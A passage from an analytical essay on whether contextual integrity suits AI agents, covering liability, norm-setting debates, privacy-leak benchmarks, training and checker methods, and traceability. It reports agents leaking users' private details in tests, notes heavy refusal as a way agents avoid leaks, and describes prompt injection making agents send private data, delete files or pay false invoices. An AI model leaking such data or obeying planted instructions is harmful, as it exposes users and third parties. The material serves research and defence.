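Medical consent is also narrower than the comparison suggests. A surgeon who finds an unrelated problem that can wait should normally ask the patient before treating it. An agent that asks the user only when it departs from the expected path follows a similar rule, but surgeons know from training and professional standards what counts as a departure. AI agents have no shared standard of this kind.

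Of these supports, liability has the closest equivalent for AI agents. Organisations answer for their agents under data protection law, and the GDPR lets people claim compensation, including for distress. Jenkins and colleagues add that the EU's revised product liability law can treat software as a product, so an injured person does not have to prove fault. But that law covers only injury, damaged property and lost data, not the unwanted disclosure of an address.

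AI agents are mostly not bound by professional rules. Jenkins and colleagues note that agents cannot yet replicate doctors' licensing regimes, ethical codes and tacit knowledge. Developers do publish rules for their models' behaviour, but a developer can rewrite its own rules, while an individual doctor cannot rewrite the profession's.

The largest gap is in loyalty. An AI agent can't owe a legal duty, and its provider doesn't generally owe users the undivided loyalty that a human agent owes a client. Jenkins and colleagues warn that advertisers, platform operators and toolmakers may shape an agent's behaviour through contracts, default settings and commercial incentives. For example, a booking agent might start with the restaurants that pay its provider and send the user's details to each of them.

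A provider could close part of this gap by promising in its contract to take no payment from the restaurants its agent contacts, to list everyone who received the user's data, and to compensate the user for disclosures outside the agreed limits. A user who then asked for a table nearby would be in much the same position as someone who asks a human assistant, and could reasonably leave the choice of restaurant to the agent.

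## Whether contextual integrity has norms for agents

Under contextual integrity, whether a restaurant should learn about a user's dietary condition depends on the norms of the social context, not on the user's consent alone. Researchers disagree about whether such norms exist for AI agents.

### Discard or adapt

The participants in Valencia who wanted to discard contextual integrity pointed to a lack of well-defined norms, while others wanted only to adapt how researchers apply it. Jenkins and colleagues explain that the norms may be hard to identify because an agent can work in many contexts at once, turn one instruction into actions across several services, and help shape the settings in which people expect privacy. They suggest recognising an "agentic AI context", which would require new concepts and engineering methods.

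Treating everything an agent does as one context fits awkwardly with Nissenbaum's theory, in which a context is a part of social life with its own roles and purposes. Healthcare is a context because doctors, nurses and patients have roles in curing illness. An agent that books a restaurant table in the morning and sorts medical records in the afternoon is working in two contexts.

Mussgnug (2024), in *Technology as uncharted territory*, argues more generally against treating AI as a new ethical domain. The paper quotes the computer ethicist Donald Gotterbarn, who remarked in 1991 that if using a computer makes something a matter of computer ethics, robbing someone with a scalpel is a matter of medical ethics. Mussgnug thinks the mistake does practical harm. Ethicists invent norms when they could look up existing ones, and developers get an excuse to ignore the norms of the field they are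 entering. For example, some companies present mental health chatbots as comparable to therapy and then share users' data for targeted marketing. The norms of therapy already condemn this, but they seem optional if AI is treated as a separate domain.

Mussgnug recommends a presumption in favour of existing norms, because they often contain lessons from past failures. Developers may depart from a norm if they can justify doing so, and some norms should be abandoned because they rest on racism or sexism. The presumption also applies to general-purpose models. A person who works in finance, meets friends and goes to church on Sundays has to follow different norms in each place, and Mussgnug would expect the same of a model that works across contexts.

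Mussgnug limits the argument by setting aside autonomous artificial general intelligence, which might require a fundamental rethinking of norms, and writes that the vast majority of AI work concerns systems for specific tasks. Today's agents fall somewhere between these two kinds of system. The argument clearly applies to an agent that books a table at an ordinary restaurant, but less clearly to agents that deal mainly with other agents.

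Researchers who use contextual integrity discussed agents at the University of Illinois in June 2026. Sanfilippo and Shvartzshnaider (2026) write in *The 8th PrivaCI Symposium Report* that keeping contexts apart is becoming more complex, though this is "not necessarily producing entirely new challenges". One of the studies presented there supports this view. It identified 23 distinct flows of information in 52 research proposals, and 17 of those flows crossed from one context to another, so ordinary research projects already raise the problem.

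Participants at the symposium, however, repeatedly questioned whether contextual integrity is sufficient for such interconnected systems. The opening panel, with Nissenbaum, Yan Shvartzshnaider and the computer scientist Noah Apthorpe, was about agents, and the discussion suggested that agents may require new ways of mapping information flows. The published summary does not attribute these remarks to individuals, so it is unclear which of them Nissenbaum accepts. Most people at the event already use the theory, so their doubts about it are more informative than their support.

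### One flow in five parameters

One disclosure from the dinner booking shows where contextual integrity works and where it has difficulty. Suppose the agent tells the first restaurant the user's name and that the user has coeliac disease, and the restaurant then declines the booking.

| Parameter | Value |
|---|---|
| Data subject | The user |
| Sender | Unclear |
| Recipient | The restaurant, in its role of taking bookings |
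| Attribute | A dietary condition, which is also health information |
| Transmission principle | So that the restaurant can serve the user safely |

Four of the five values are fairly easy to fill in, and they can be compared with a familiar norm. Diners tell restaurants about conditions such as coeliac disease so that the kitchen can cater for them. Someone who phones will usually ask for a table first, and may never mention the condition if the restaurant is full. A careful diner might ask beforehand whether the kitchen can cater for it, but can do this without giving a name. The agent sent the name and the condition together before it knew whether there was a table, so it seems to have committed a minor breach of the norm.

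This verdict is firmer than the one from consent, because contextual integrity depends more on what diners and restaurants generally expect than on the vague wording of the user's request. The refusal doesn't affect the verdict, because it came after the disclosure.

The sender is harder to identify, because the agent could have any of several roles.

| Role of the agent | Nearest precedent | Flows to assess |
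|---|---|---|
| The user's instrument | A telephone | User to restaurant |
| The user's representative | A personal assistant | User to assistant, then assistant to restaurant |
| Its provider's service | A booking company | User to company, then company to restaurant |

If the agent is an instrument, the user is the sender and there is only one flow. If it is a representative or a service, someone else receives the condition before the restaurant does. How the analyst classifies the agent can therefore determine whether they notice the provider at all. A phone company carries its customers' calls, but law and custom restrict it from listening, so nobody counts it as a recipient. An agent's provider often processes the user's text on its own servers and may keep it, so treating such an agent as a telephone would leave out a recipient.

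The word "agent" makes this mistake easier to make. As Sanfilippo and Shvartzshnaider report, symposium participants warned that the term can obscure who is acting, in whose interests, and where the data goes. It may lead users to overestimate their control while masking commercial incentives and conflicts of interest. People may assume that a booking agent works for them even if restaurants pay its provider.

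Better information would remove much of the uncertainty. Complete logs would show who received the condition, and contracts would show what each company may do with it, so the analyst could assess every step separately instead of choosing between the roles. But logs cannot show what role an agent *ought* to have, such as whether it should keep its user's confidences from its own provider. According to *The 7th PrivaCI report* (Engelmann and Shvartzshnaider, 2025), researchers at the previous year's symposium saw a need to extend the theory to non-human "agents" such as language models, which influence social processes although they lack subjectivity.

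AI agents may require new norms more than a new theory. A medical interpreter hears everything a patient says and repeats it to the doctor, so the interpreter is both a recipient and a sender. Hospitals give interpreters duties of confidentiality, and contextual integrity can describe this arrangement with its usual five parameters. An agent's provider could accept similar duties.

### How machine-learning researchers apply the theory

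Many computer scientists have used contextual integrity to test language models, but their results may not show whether the theory suits agents. In *Contextual Integrity is Inadequately Applied to Language Models*, Shvartzshnaider and Duddu (2025) argue that this work leaves out much of the theory. They identify four basic tenets and compare them with nine earlier works, five on chatbots and four on agents.

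| Tenet | Works that follow it |
|---|---|
| Privacy is the appropriate flow of information | 1 of 9 |
| Appropriate flows conform to privacy norms | 0 of 9 |
| Five parameters define a flow | 7 of 9 |
| A further evaluation tests whether norms and breaches are legitimate | 0 of 9 |

Most of the works borrow contextual integrity's five parameters but not the reasons for using them. Several treat privacy as keeping sensitive data secret or sharing as little as possible, although the theory rejects both definitions. Others use laws or survey answers in place of norms. Shvartzshnaider and Duddu object that photographing a stranger on a train may be legal and still violate that person's privacy. Survey answers can also wrongly suggest a violation, since patients may dislike even a justified norm, such as doctors' duty to report certain diseases.

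They also notice that some researchers treat an agent as a sender without stating its role or capacity. The theory includes roles because a doctor can properly share a fact that a receptionist should not. A test that records the sender only as "the agent" leaves out its role, which is the hardest part of the dinner example.

If Shvartzshnaider and Duddu are right, a model can fail one of these tests even if the theory has norms for agents, and it can score well without respecting privacy in Nissenbaum's sense. They accept that parts of the framework are useful on their own, as long as researchers don't claim to have tested the whole theory.

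Their standard is demanding, though, because if neither laws nor surveys are enough to establish a norm, researchers need another way to find one. Shvartzshnaider and Duddu suggest deliberation among academics, officials and people from industry. That might work for a hospital choosing a new records system, but it is little help to an engineer whose agent will send twelve pieces of personal information within a few seconds, unless the deliberation has already covered similar cases. So it can be hard to say exactly what the norms are even in settled contexts, and this is a better argument against the theory than the novelty of agents.

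### When no norm exists

Contextual integrity already provides for missing norms. Nissenbaum and Shvartzshnaider allow that a lacuna, or gap in the norms, may arise because a practice is "genuinely novel". The analyst then weighs interests, principles and the purposes of the context. The absence of norms alone therefore doesn't justify discarding the theory.

Suppose an agent sends the user's name and coeliac disease to fifty restaurants at once and picks the best offer. Hardly anyone phones fifty restaurants, so there is little custom to judge this by. The user gains a wider choice of tables, but fifty businesses learn about the disease and at most one of them needs to. Any company that runs the booking software for many of the restaurants gains more knowledge, and so more power, than any single restaurant would. The user also had no say in who found out. The agent could have served the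 purposes of dining out equally well by asking each restaurant for a gluten-free table without giving a name. The enquiries are therefore inappropriate with the user's name attached but would be fine without it.

*Why you should not use CI to evaluate socially disruptive technology* (Prégent, 2025) makes the fullest case that this procedure cannot rescue the theory. Among other things, it objects to filling a gap with norms from another context. Nissenbaum, for example, compared search engines to libraries and concluded that search companies should protect people's searches much as librarians protect readers' records. Prégent replies that a norm gets its authority from the context that shaped it, so it cannot simply be moved to another. Another analyst could have compared the web to newspapers or television, which make information open to all, and found nothing wrong with tracking searches.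 Libraries do not have a single norm either, since the USA Patriot Act allowed the government to obtain librarians' records after the attacks of 11 September 2001.

A badly chosen comparison can make a new practice look normal, so that nobody evaluates it. This is a real danger with agents, and comparing an agent to a telephone is an example. But it is only an argument against borrowing norms carelessly, and Nissenbaum has since accepted that analysts can do without the comparison. An analyst who admits that there is no norm for an agent's role goes straight to evaluating the practice.

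Prégent also objects that the evaluation depends on who carries it out. Nissenbaum says that the purposes of American healthcare include curing illness and relieving suffering. Prégent answers that someone could look at how the system operates and conclude that its dominant values are efficiency and getting drugs to market quickly. Similarly, someone who thinks the purpose of restaurants is to feed people safely would find the fifty named enquiries excessive, but a restaurant owner might defend them by saying that the purpose also includes getting to know potential customers.

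Finally, Prégent argues that some technologies, such as the contraceptive pill and the World Wide Web, change the values themselves. During such a change, analysts have no settled norms or purposes to rely on, so they can apply the theory only in retrospect. In *Socially Disruptive Technologies, Contextual Integrity, and Conservatism About Moral Change*, van de Poel (2022) makes the milder point that the theory's conservatism may be a problem when people face new kinds of moral issues.

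This last objection would be serious if agents changed what contexts are for. An agent that books a table or fills in a medical form doesn't change why people eat out or see doctors. Agents might disrupt friendship more if people let them handle most of their messages, because a personal reply is part of what friends value. Prégent doesn't say how much disruption is too much, and admits that it may be unclear whether a technology qualifies. So the objection may succeed for particular contexts, but it does not show that the theory fails for agents in general.

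The lacuna procedure therefore answers the charge that contextual integrity offers no guidance where norms are missing. Analysts no longer have to find a norm, but they must instead agree on harms, principles and purposes. The theory gives them less distinctive help with this, since an ethicist who had never heard of it would also weigh harms and fairness. Nissenbaum has conceded that the relevant norms are sometimes impossible to find, but replies that rival theories of privacy do no better in those cases. Her reply is a reason to keep her theory over existing rivals, but it doesn't justify giving up the search for a better one.

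Somebody also has to carry out the evaluation. Diamantis (2025), in *The Danger of Contextual Integrity*, warns that the theory's complexity favours well-funded companies in court, since they can argue about it more skilfully than the people who sue them. An agent's provider could pay experts to argue that the purposes of dining out include its own product. Timing is also a problem, because an agent may meet a gap in the norms halfway through a task. People would have to evaluate whole classes of flows beforehand, and an agent that met an unevaluated flow would have to withhold the information or ask its user.

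### When agents help to form the norms

Jenkins and colleagues worry that agents will influence the norms people use to judge them. Suppose most booking agents send a name, phone number, address and dietary condition with every enquiry. Restaurants come to expect all four, booking forms start to require them, and after a few years nobody finds it odd. The providers' default setting has then become the norm, and because the flow conforms to it, the procedure in Nissenbaum and Shvartzshnaider's glossary ends without evaluating the flow.

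Something similar may have happened with software in schools. In a study that Sanfilippo and Shvartzshnaider summarise, Jake Chanenson and Marshini Chetty interviewed 19 high school students. Most were comfortable with schools collecting academic data, and many assumed that any platform their school had chosen was safe, but about half were uneasy about monitoring tools. Students often cannot refuse to use the software, so their acceptance may reflect compliance more than approval. Participants in a discussion of this and two other studies noted that while people are still negotiating a norm, it is hard to tell whether contextual integrity describes the norm or prescribes what it should be.

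Companies can also do this deliberately. Apthorpe used the term "context gaming" for shaping users' expectations, for instance through misleading design, so that a questionable flow seems acceptable. He proposed using contextual integrity together with data minimisation. Sharing the diner's home address would fail the minimisation test even if everyone had come to expect it. Companies can get round minimisation by defining their purposes broadly, but getting round both tests would be harder because they have different weaknesses.

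Engelmann and Shvartzshnaider describe another proposal, by Kat Roemmich, Florian Schaub and Kirsten Martin, to add a moral minimum. Under it, a flow is unjust if it pushes someone below the basic conditions of human dignity, such as bodily health and belonging with others, even if it serves the purposes of its context. This would identify some serious harms that people have got used to, but probably not the sharing of an unnecessary address.

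Mussgnug defends trusting norms because they can embody long experience of a practice. A norm that came from providers' default settings a few years ago embodies very little, so there is less reason to trust it. This suggests a more general remedy. Before accepting that a flow conforms to a norm, an analyst should ask how the norm arose, and evaluate the practice anyway if the practice itself created the norm. This would revise the glossary's procedure, though it agrees with Nissenbaum's requirement that norms be legitimate. The revision would be just as useful for social media, so agents are not the only reason to make it.

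### From information flows to actions

Because agents do more than pass on information, Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian (2026) want to extend the theory of contextual integrity. In *AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections*, they argue that prompt injection is better understood as a breach of contextual integrity than as instructions hidden in data, which is the usual account. In their example, an email asks for a travel refund and says that the head of department has approved it. Whether the request is appropriate depends on whether the approval is real. An agent that ignored every claim in its emails would be safe from false approvals, but it would also ignore genuine ones.

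They keep the five parameters but apply them to what an agent does.

| Parameter | In a flow of information | In an agent's action |
|---|---|---|
| Sender | Who passes on the information | Who made the request |
| Recipient | Who receives it | Who receives the result of the action |
| Data subject | Whom it is about | Whose data or interests the action affects |
| Attribute | The kind of information | The action or transfer requested |
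| Transmission principle | The condition on the flow | The authority for the action |

On this account, an attacker either gives the agent a false value for one of the parameters, such as an approval that nobody gave, or leads it to misjudge whether the action is legitimate. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian argue informally that no fixed policy can stop every such attack without also blocking some legitimate requests, because the agent may lack the evidence to tell the two apart. A human clerk who reads the same email has the same problem, and solves it by phoning the head of department. The argument therefore applies mainly to agents that cannot check a claim.

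The extension is unnecessary for some attacks. If planted text makes an agent send private conversations to a stranger, information about the user has gone to the wrong recipient, which is already a violation under Nissenbaum's theory. But planted text might instead make an agent delete a shared file or pay a false invoice. Those actions can be wrong for reasons unrelated to anyone's personal information, so the original theory gives no basis for judging them, even if the analyst has perfect records. To cover such cases, Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian have to change what several of the theory's parameters mean.

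Others have also openly extended contextual integrity beyond privacy to other kinds of norm. In 2022 the philosopher Elizabeth O'Neill proposed generalising it into a way of evaluating technological change, and Mussgnug applies it to professional standards such as the steps psychiatrists follow to rule out other diagnoses. Van de Poel replied to O'Neill that even the wider version might miss some morally relevant effects of a technology.

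Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian change the transmission principle most. They narrow it from any condition on an information flow to the user's delegation, meaning what the user has told or allowed the agent to do. Suppose a manager tells an agent to email an employee's diagnosis to the whole team. The manager has authorised this, but it plainly breaks workplace norms. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian would probably catch the problem when they ask whether third parties have enough protection. The violation shows up earlier in Nissenbaum's theory, because the manager's permission is not the relevant condition there.

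The extension is therefore better described as a new theory of appropriate action, modelled on contextual integrity, than as a refinement of it. Researchers can adopt it without changing their theory of privacy. Security engineers can already describe a hijacked agent as a confused deputy, but the new theory adds a way to say whose requests an agent should act on. For example, a colleague may ask someone's agent to confirm a meeting but may not approve their own refund, and both rules come from office norms that existed before agents.

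## What tests of contextual integrity in agents show

Computer scientists have built many tests of whether agents follow existing norms about who may see what, and most agents fail them often. Designers have to assume a norm exists before they can say an agent broke it, so a failed test shows a problem with the agent rather than with contextual integrity. The theory would be in doubt if people could not agree on the norms, but there is much less evidence about whether they agree.

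### How a test works

*Capable but Careless* (Goel and Gurevych, 2026) uses a fairly typical design. Each scenario consists of the contents of a user's apps, a task, a recipient, a list of items the agent's message must include, and a list of items it must leave out. The agent can see every item on both lists. It completes the task if its message contains every required item and leaks if the message contains any prohibited item, so it can complete the task and still leak.

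Because an agent that refused every task would never leak, Goel and Gurevych also calculate the leakage rate on attempted tasks, dividing an agent's overall leakage rate by the share of tasks it did not refuse. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 leaked in 18.8% of scenarios but refused 41.9% of them, so its leakage rate on attempted tasks was 18.8 / 58.1, or 32.4%.

A designer who turned the dinner booking into a scenario could put the user's name on the first list and the home address on the second. The dietary condition is harder to place, since a restaurant needs to know about it only if a table is available. Neither list allows for doubtful items, so the designer has to choose one or leave the item out.

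### Tests of single agents

Goel and Gurevych tested 15 agents on 117 scenarios in a simulated workspace with six apps, including a calendar, a messenger and a to-do list. The scenarios tested whether agents would include private items displayed next to the ones they needed, answer a vague request with everything they could find, or send someone material meant for somebody else. On average, the agents completed 68.8% of tasks and leaked information in 67.9%. More capable agents did not consistently leak less. Among agents that completed more than three quarters of the tasks, leakage on attempted tasks ranged from 14.0% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 to 98.3% for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro.

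In that test the agents received the contents of the apps as text. Goel and Gurevych also had two Claude models operate the apps on screen. Many of these runs ended before the agent had sent anything, but Opus 4.7 leaked in 6 of the 14 runs that produced a message or other output, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 8 of 10. In one run, a user told the agent that Nora wanted a status update and asked it to send her "the remaining" items on a to-do list. Opus 4.7 sent all twelve. The scorer counted four of them as leaks, including the items about the plumber, the vet and the dry cleaner. The user probably did not want Nora to read about the vet, but the agent followed the request literally, and some people would blame the request rather than the agent.

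*AgentSCOPE* (Ngong, Murugesan and colleagues, 2026) examines every step of a task as well as the final message. It treats each step (user to agent, agent to tool, tool to agent, and agent to recipient) as a flow with its own five parameters. In one of its 62 scenarios, a user called Emma asks her assistant to tell her manager that she is ill. The assistant searches her calendar and email, and the results include fertility appointments. Even if the message to the manager does not mention the appointments, *AgentSCOPE* records a violation, because the agent received information that the task did not require.

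The tests covered seven OpenAI and Anthropic models, the newest from 2025. The final message leaked information in 24–40% of scenarios, but 82–94% contained a violation at some step. Most violations occurred when Emma told the agent more than it needed or when a tool returned too much, so the higher figure largely reflects information reaching Emma's own assistant. A human assistant who looks through a diary for free afternoons also sees the clinic appointments, and few people would call that a breach. If the agent's provider keeps the appointments on its servers, a company has learned about Emma's fertility treatment, which is more serious. The 82–94% figure depends on a strict view of what role an agent has, and people have not settled what that role is.

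In October, Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) published a larger test called AgentCIScope, with 936 tasks in 11 applications such as Gmail, Slack and WhatsApp. They made 12 agents by combining eight models with four agent frameworks, the software that runs a model as an agent. In one task, a recruiting coordinator asks the agent to update the hiring manager on job applicants. An agent running GPT-6 Astra found a background check and told the manager about an applicant's criminal record from 2017.

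Claude Opus 5 in Claude Code leaked least often, in 32.5% of tasks. The same model leaked in 43.6% of tasks when run in OpenClaw, so the software around a model also affects how often it leaks. When Guo, Chen and colleagues ran every task five times, the share of tasks with at least one leak rose by 4 to 19 percentage points. A single run without a leak is therefore weak evidence that an agent will protect the same information next time.

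| Test | Agents | Scenarios or tasks | Completed | Leaked in the final output or to an outsider |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capable but Careless | 15 | 117 | 44–97% | 14–98% |
| AgentSCOPE | 7 | 62 | 63–79% | 24–40% |
| AgentCIScope | 12 | 936 | 94–99% | 33–94% |

These rates are a poor guide to how often agents leak in everyday use. Goel and Gurevych searched for scenarios in which other agents leaked, and Guo, Chen and colleagues kept only tasks on which a trial agent had leaked. Guo, Chen and colleagues also reworded instructions to make leaks more likely. In the recruiting task, the coordinator asks for the source's own wording on anything that affects where an applicant stands, and a pending background check arguably does. Comparisons between agents are more reliable, because every agent faced the same tasks.

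Agents protected some kinds of information much better than others. In AgentCIScope, they leaked personal preferences 84.7% of the time and booking details 76.5%, but US social security numbers 29.4% and credit card details 17.1%. They seem to recognise data that is sensitive almost everywhere, but to do worse when sensitivity depends on who receives the data, which is mainly what contextual integrity is about.

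### How disclosure spreads among agents

An agent may also behave differently among other agents. In *Got a Secret?*, Priyanshu, Vijay and Pahwa (2026) simulated a discussion site modelled on Moltbook, a platform for AI agents that had two million members within weeks of its launch. They gave each of 2,533 agents a fictional user with about 97 private details on matters such as health, money and work. For 25 simulated days, the agents posted, replied and voted in 124 communities. About 2,500 of their 111,209 posts and replies revealed private information, although nobody had asked for it.

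A reply leaked 12.8% of the time if the previous reply had leaked, and 1.6% of the time if it had not. Priyanshu and colleagues conclude that disclosure is contagious. This is plausible because an agent reads the earlier disclosures in a thread before it answers. But some of the eightfold difference probably comes from the subject of the thread. More than 16% of items leaked in the community for introductions, compared with under 2% in some technical communities. Threads that invite introductions would contain successive leaks even if the agents did not influence each other.

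In a second experiment, Priyanshu and colleagues placed single agents in frozen copies of the site, most of which contained planted posts by agents chatting about their users. They told some agents not to reveal private information. This instruction cut the number of posts that leaked such information from 2,296 to 482 for GPT-5, but only from 2,624 to 2,102 for GPT-4o.

The model that scored the posts was not given the surrounding thread, so it could not assess whether a disclosure suited its context, as contextual integrity requires. It counted any detail that matched the user's profile as a leak, whether a first name in an introduction or a diagnosis in a discussion of software. Facts about identity were the most common kind of leak. Priyanshu and colleagues therefore treat their counts as an upper bound.

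They argue that a community can redefine what seems appropriate to the agents in it. If so, agents can create an apparent norm within days without any person choosing it. A provider's default setting can also become a norm, but someone at the company chose the setting. An analyst who inferred the introductions community's norms from its members' usual behavior might conclude that agents may post their users' employers and illnesses there. The users, whose information it is, never took part. Nissenbaum's requirement that norms be legitimate rules out that conclusion, so the experiment doesn't undermine judging information flows by norms.

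A single agent may have a similar effect on itself. *Disclosure Begets Disclosure* (2026) describes a self-reinforcing loop in agents with persistent memory.

### Training a model to reason about norms

Agents can be trained to think about the context before they disclose anything. *Reinforcement Learning for Scalable and Trustworthy Intelligent Systems* (2026) summarises a method called CI-RL, in which the model reasons about which information suits the task before it answers. The training rewards it for including required details and leaving out restricted ones. Training on about 700 artificial examples substantially reduced inappropriate disclosure, and the improvement carried over to PrivacyLens, an established benchmark of agents' messages.

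*PrivacyAlign* (Tamber, Puri and colleagues, 2026) retested the method on 200 new cases and also counted answers that left out something the task needed. It compared the method with its own, in which the model that scores answers during training can read what people said about two earlier answers to the same request. The table gives the results for Qwen3-8B, a small open model.

| Qwen3-8B | Leaked | Left out something needed | Did neither |
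|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 74.6% | 41.2% | 13.3% |
| After CI-RL | 42.9% | 54.2% | 25.7% |
| After training with people's judgements | 41.2% | 48.8% | 28.1% |

Both methods greatly reduced leaks, but the model also became less helpful, and about seven in ten answers still had at least one of the two faults. Tamber and colleagues trained only small models. GPT-5.5, without this training, leaked in 23.3% of the same cases and had neither fault in 63.2%.

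### Enforcing norms outside the agent

A second approach checks what the agent sends without changing the agent itself. Wang and Zhang (2026) built such a checker in *AgentPrivArena*. As the agent reads emails and files, a separate model lists the possible flows of information by their five parameters. Before the agent sends anything, the checker allows each flow, replaces its details with more general ones, or blocks it. This resembles reference monitors and information-flow control in systems security, except that a language model makes the decisions.

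Wang and Zhang tested the checker with five models on 389 tasks adapted from PrivacyLens. Without protection, the agents leaked private information in 46.8% of tasks. A general instruction to respect privacy reduced this to 43.0%, and the checker reduced it to 17.8%. Helpfulness barely changed, from 2.60 to 2.59 on a scale from 0 to 3. Three language models scored the results, and Wang and Zhang have not yet compared these scores with human judgments. Many of the remaining leaks probably got past the checker's first step, which missed 29.5% of the protected facts the agents had read.

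They also gave the checker two simpler rules. When it checked only whether a fact identified someone other than the user, leakage was 26.5%. When it applied data minimisation, checking whether the fact was necessary for the task, leakage was 19.7%, less than two points higher than with contextual integrity. These scenarios may contain few cases in which data minimisation and contextual integrity give different results, such as a detail that would help with the task but that the recipient should not have.

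Instructions can work much better than they did for Wang and Zhang. Goel and Gurevych gave three agents more concrete instructions, such as to name the recipient and the norms that apply to that person before writing. Leakage on attempted tasks fell from 51.7% to between 15.8% and 19.0%, and the agents completed more tasks. The two studies used different scenarios, so it is hard to tell how much of the difference in results comes from the wording of the instructions.

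*Privacy Conductor* (Thornton, Pritom and colleagues, 2026) does not let language models decide who may receive a document. In its simulated clinic, a person labels each document with its sensitivity and the roles that may receive it, and an ordinary program applies the labels. The program handled all 2,520 combinations of person and document as its policy required. When six language models wrote the labels instead, they matched the human labels for sensitivity on 78–86% of documents, but their lists of permitted recipients matched on only 23–80%, depending on the model and its settings. When the same model labelled the same documents five times, between 13 and 124 of the access decisions changed.

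Thornton and colleagues explain that a document's contents show how sensitive it is but do not determine who ought to receive it. Someone with authority has to set that norm. Their reference labels came from a single annotator, however, so a model that disagreed with a label may have made a mistake or given an answer that another competent person would have given.

### Whether people agree on the norms

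Many of these papers report high agreement among human judges, but often on questions other than whether the information should be shared. Goel and Gurevych's annotators checked whether the automatic scorer had classified outputs correctly, given the lists. In *CI-Work* (2026), a test of agents in companies, annotators agreed with one another 84–86% of the time about whether an agent had used sensitive information. People who agree that a message mentions a diagnosis may still disagree about whether it should.

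Guo, Chen and colleagues say they kept an item on their prohibited list only if three personas with different attitudes to privacy all objected to its disclosure. But one language model played all three, so their agreement is weak evidence of what people would object to. As a more useful check, a human annotator reviewed the labels for 50 tasks and accepted 94.3% of the 157 prohibited items and 99.4% of the 180 permitted ones. This was only one person, though, who may have been inclined to accept existing labels.

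In the disputed items, the annotator thought that hotel staff could properly learn some of a guest's preferences, that a scholarship committee might need detailed marks, and that a bank manager could not expect to know the purpose of a withdrawal. These doubts are all about how much a recipient needs to know, and someone writing the same email by hand would have them too. They are also a reason to discount slightly the very high leakage rate for personal preferences, since some of those disclosures may have been acceptable.

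Tamber and colleagues provide the best figures on ordinary people's judgements. They recruited 599 annotators from more than 20 countries, who marked whether each answer leaked sensitive information and whether it left out something relevant. Cohen's kappa measures how far agreement exceeds chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Kappa is 0 when agreement is no better than chance and 1 when it is perfect. On leaks, pairs of annotators agreed 78.4% of the time, for a kappa of 0.558. On omissions they agreed 75.8% of the time, but kappa was only 0.120. Annotators marked just 16.5% of answers as leaving something out, so two people marking answers at random at that rate would agree about 72% of the time (0.165² + 0.835²). Annotators also saw only the two answers they were comparing, without the emails and files behind them, so they often couldn't know what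 was missing.

Disagreement on about one leak judgement in five is substantial, but too little to suggest that there are no privacy norms. Tamber and colleagues allow that these norms "may be pluralistic, not just noisy". They also chose cases that agents get wrong, and people may agree more about routine messages. Some of the disagreement may be about what a text reveals rather than about norms. For *Privacy Disclosure Control Benchmark (PDC-Bench)* (2026), eight annotators followed a written guideline on what a text reveals about a person, and pairs of them agreed only 57–66% of the time on each of three criteria. These judgements did not cover whether the disclosure was appropriate.

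Evidence against contextual integrity for agents in particular would have to show that people agree about a disclosure when a person makes it but not when an agent does. The closest is a survey of 169 people by Guo, Xu and colleagues, now titled *It's My Agent, Not Me* (2025). For each scenario, participants judged nine versions of a message that varied in detail and in how clearly they identified someone. One version said that a friend was settling into a healthier routine, while another gave her name, the park where she jogs and the organisation whose meeting she attended.

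When an AI agent sent the message, participants were warier of identifying details, but recipients were more willing to accept detailed messages about a third person if nothing identified that person. Contextual integrity can accommodate these differences because changing the sender creates a new information flow. A shift in what people accept also doesn't mean that they disagree with one another.

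The survey measured whether people were comfortable, which is a preference rather than a norm. Shvartzshnaider and Duddu make this objection to much of the research. Since every scenario broke an ordinary norm, the participants were also judging how much of a breach they would tolerate. None of these studies asked people whether an agent may read a clinic appointment while it looks for a free afternoon, or whether its provider may keep what it read. Disagreement on these questions would damage the theory more than disagreement about the final message, because existing norms give less guidance on the agent's role than on any other part of the flow.

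## Tracing an agent's actions to those responsible

When an agent discloses something it should not have, somebody has to find out how it happened and who should put it right. *Outlining Traceability* treats traceability as the practical means of doing this. Kroll collected descriptions of traceability from AI principles and policy documents around the world, worked out what they require of software, and compared those requirements with existing technology. Kroll found in 2021 that the available tools fell short of the requirements, so incomplete traceability predates today's agents.

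### Four questions

People who ask for traceability may want to know what happened, which component caused it, why, or who must answer for it. If an agent sends a diner's home address to a restaurant, a list of sent messages shows what happened. To identify the component, an investigator must find out whether the model included the address or the booking tool added it from a stored profile. The reason may be an earlier decision, such as a developer's choice to use one form for both restaurant bookings and takeaway deliveries. Who must answer for the disclosure is a legal and moral question, and it may be the agent's provider even if the restaurant's form had a field for the address.

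Definitions of traceability differ in scope. *Security, Privacy, and Ethical Risks in OpenClaw* (2026) defines it as the ability to reconstruct how an agent's action came about from its inputs, intermediate decisions, memory use and tool calls. This definition doesn't cover who must answer for the action. *From Traceability to Justifiability* (2026), a paper on software that agents help to write, quotes a definition under which each element of a product "establishes its reason for existing". According to the paper, organisations approximate this in practice with ticket keys, build numbers and consistent identifiers. A ticket number links code to the request behind it but doesn't show whether the request was a good idea.

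Records alone don't establish who is responsible for an agent's actions. Cooper, Laufer and colleagues (2022) revisit four barriers to accountability that Nissenbaum described in 1996. One is that so many people contribute to a system that none of them seems responsible, and another is that people blame the computer. A company with perfect logs can still blame the agent. European regulators reject that excuse and hold organisations responsible for their agents, even where the division between controller and processor is unclear.

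### Records and replays

An investigator can trace a non-deterministic agent's actions if they were logged. The log can show that the agent sent an address at 7.04 pm, whether or not it would do so again. Non-determinism can seem a more serious problem for traceability than it is, because engineers often investigate a fault by running the program again, which does require a repeatable system. *From Observability to Significance in Distributed Information Systems* (2019) complains of a similar confusion in IT between tracing a cause and rolling a system back.

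Under some accountability rules, auditors must be able to reproduce a system's results. Partnership on AI's *Requirement 9*, which concerns software that estimates defendants' risk in the US criminal justice system, calls for an audit trail that lets auditors repeat the calculation for each person. This is reasonable for a fixed formula, but an agent that receives the same dinner request twice may contact different restaurants each time.

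Non-determinism mainly makes it harder to find the component at fault and explain why it failed. Engineers often do both using counterfactuals, asking whether the failure would still have happened if one component had worked properly. *Towards a Unified Model of Accountability Infrastructures* (2016) mentions researchers who analysed faults in real-time and embedded systems this way. One rerun is enough for a deterministic program, but an investigator has to run both versions of an agent many times and compare the results. If the agent sent the address in 60 of 100 runs with a certain sentence in its instructions, and in 5 of 100 without it, the sentence made the disclosure much more likely, though the agent might have sent the address on this occasion anyway.

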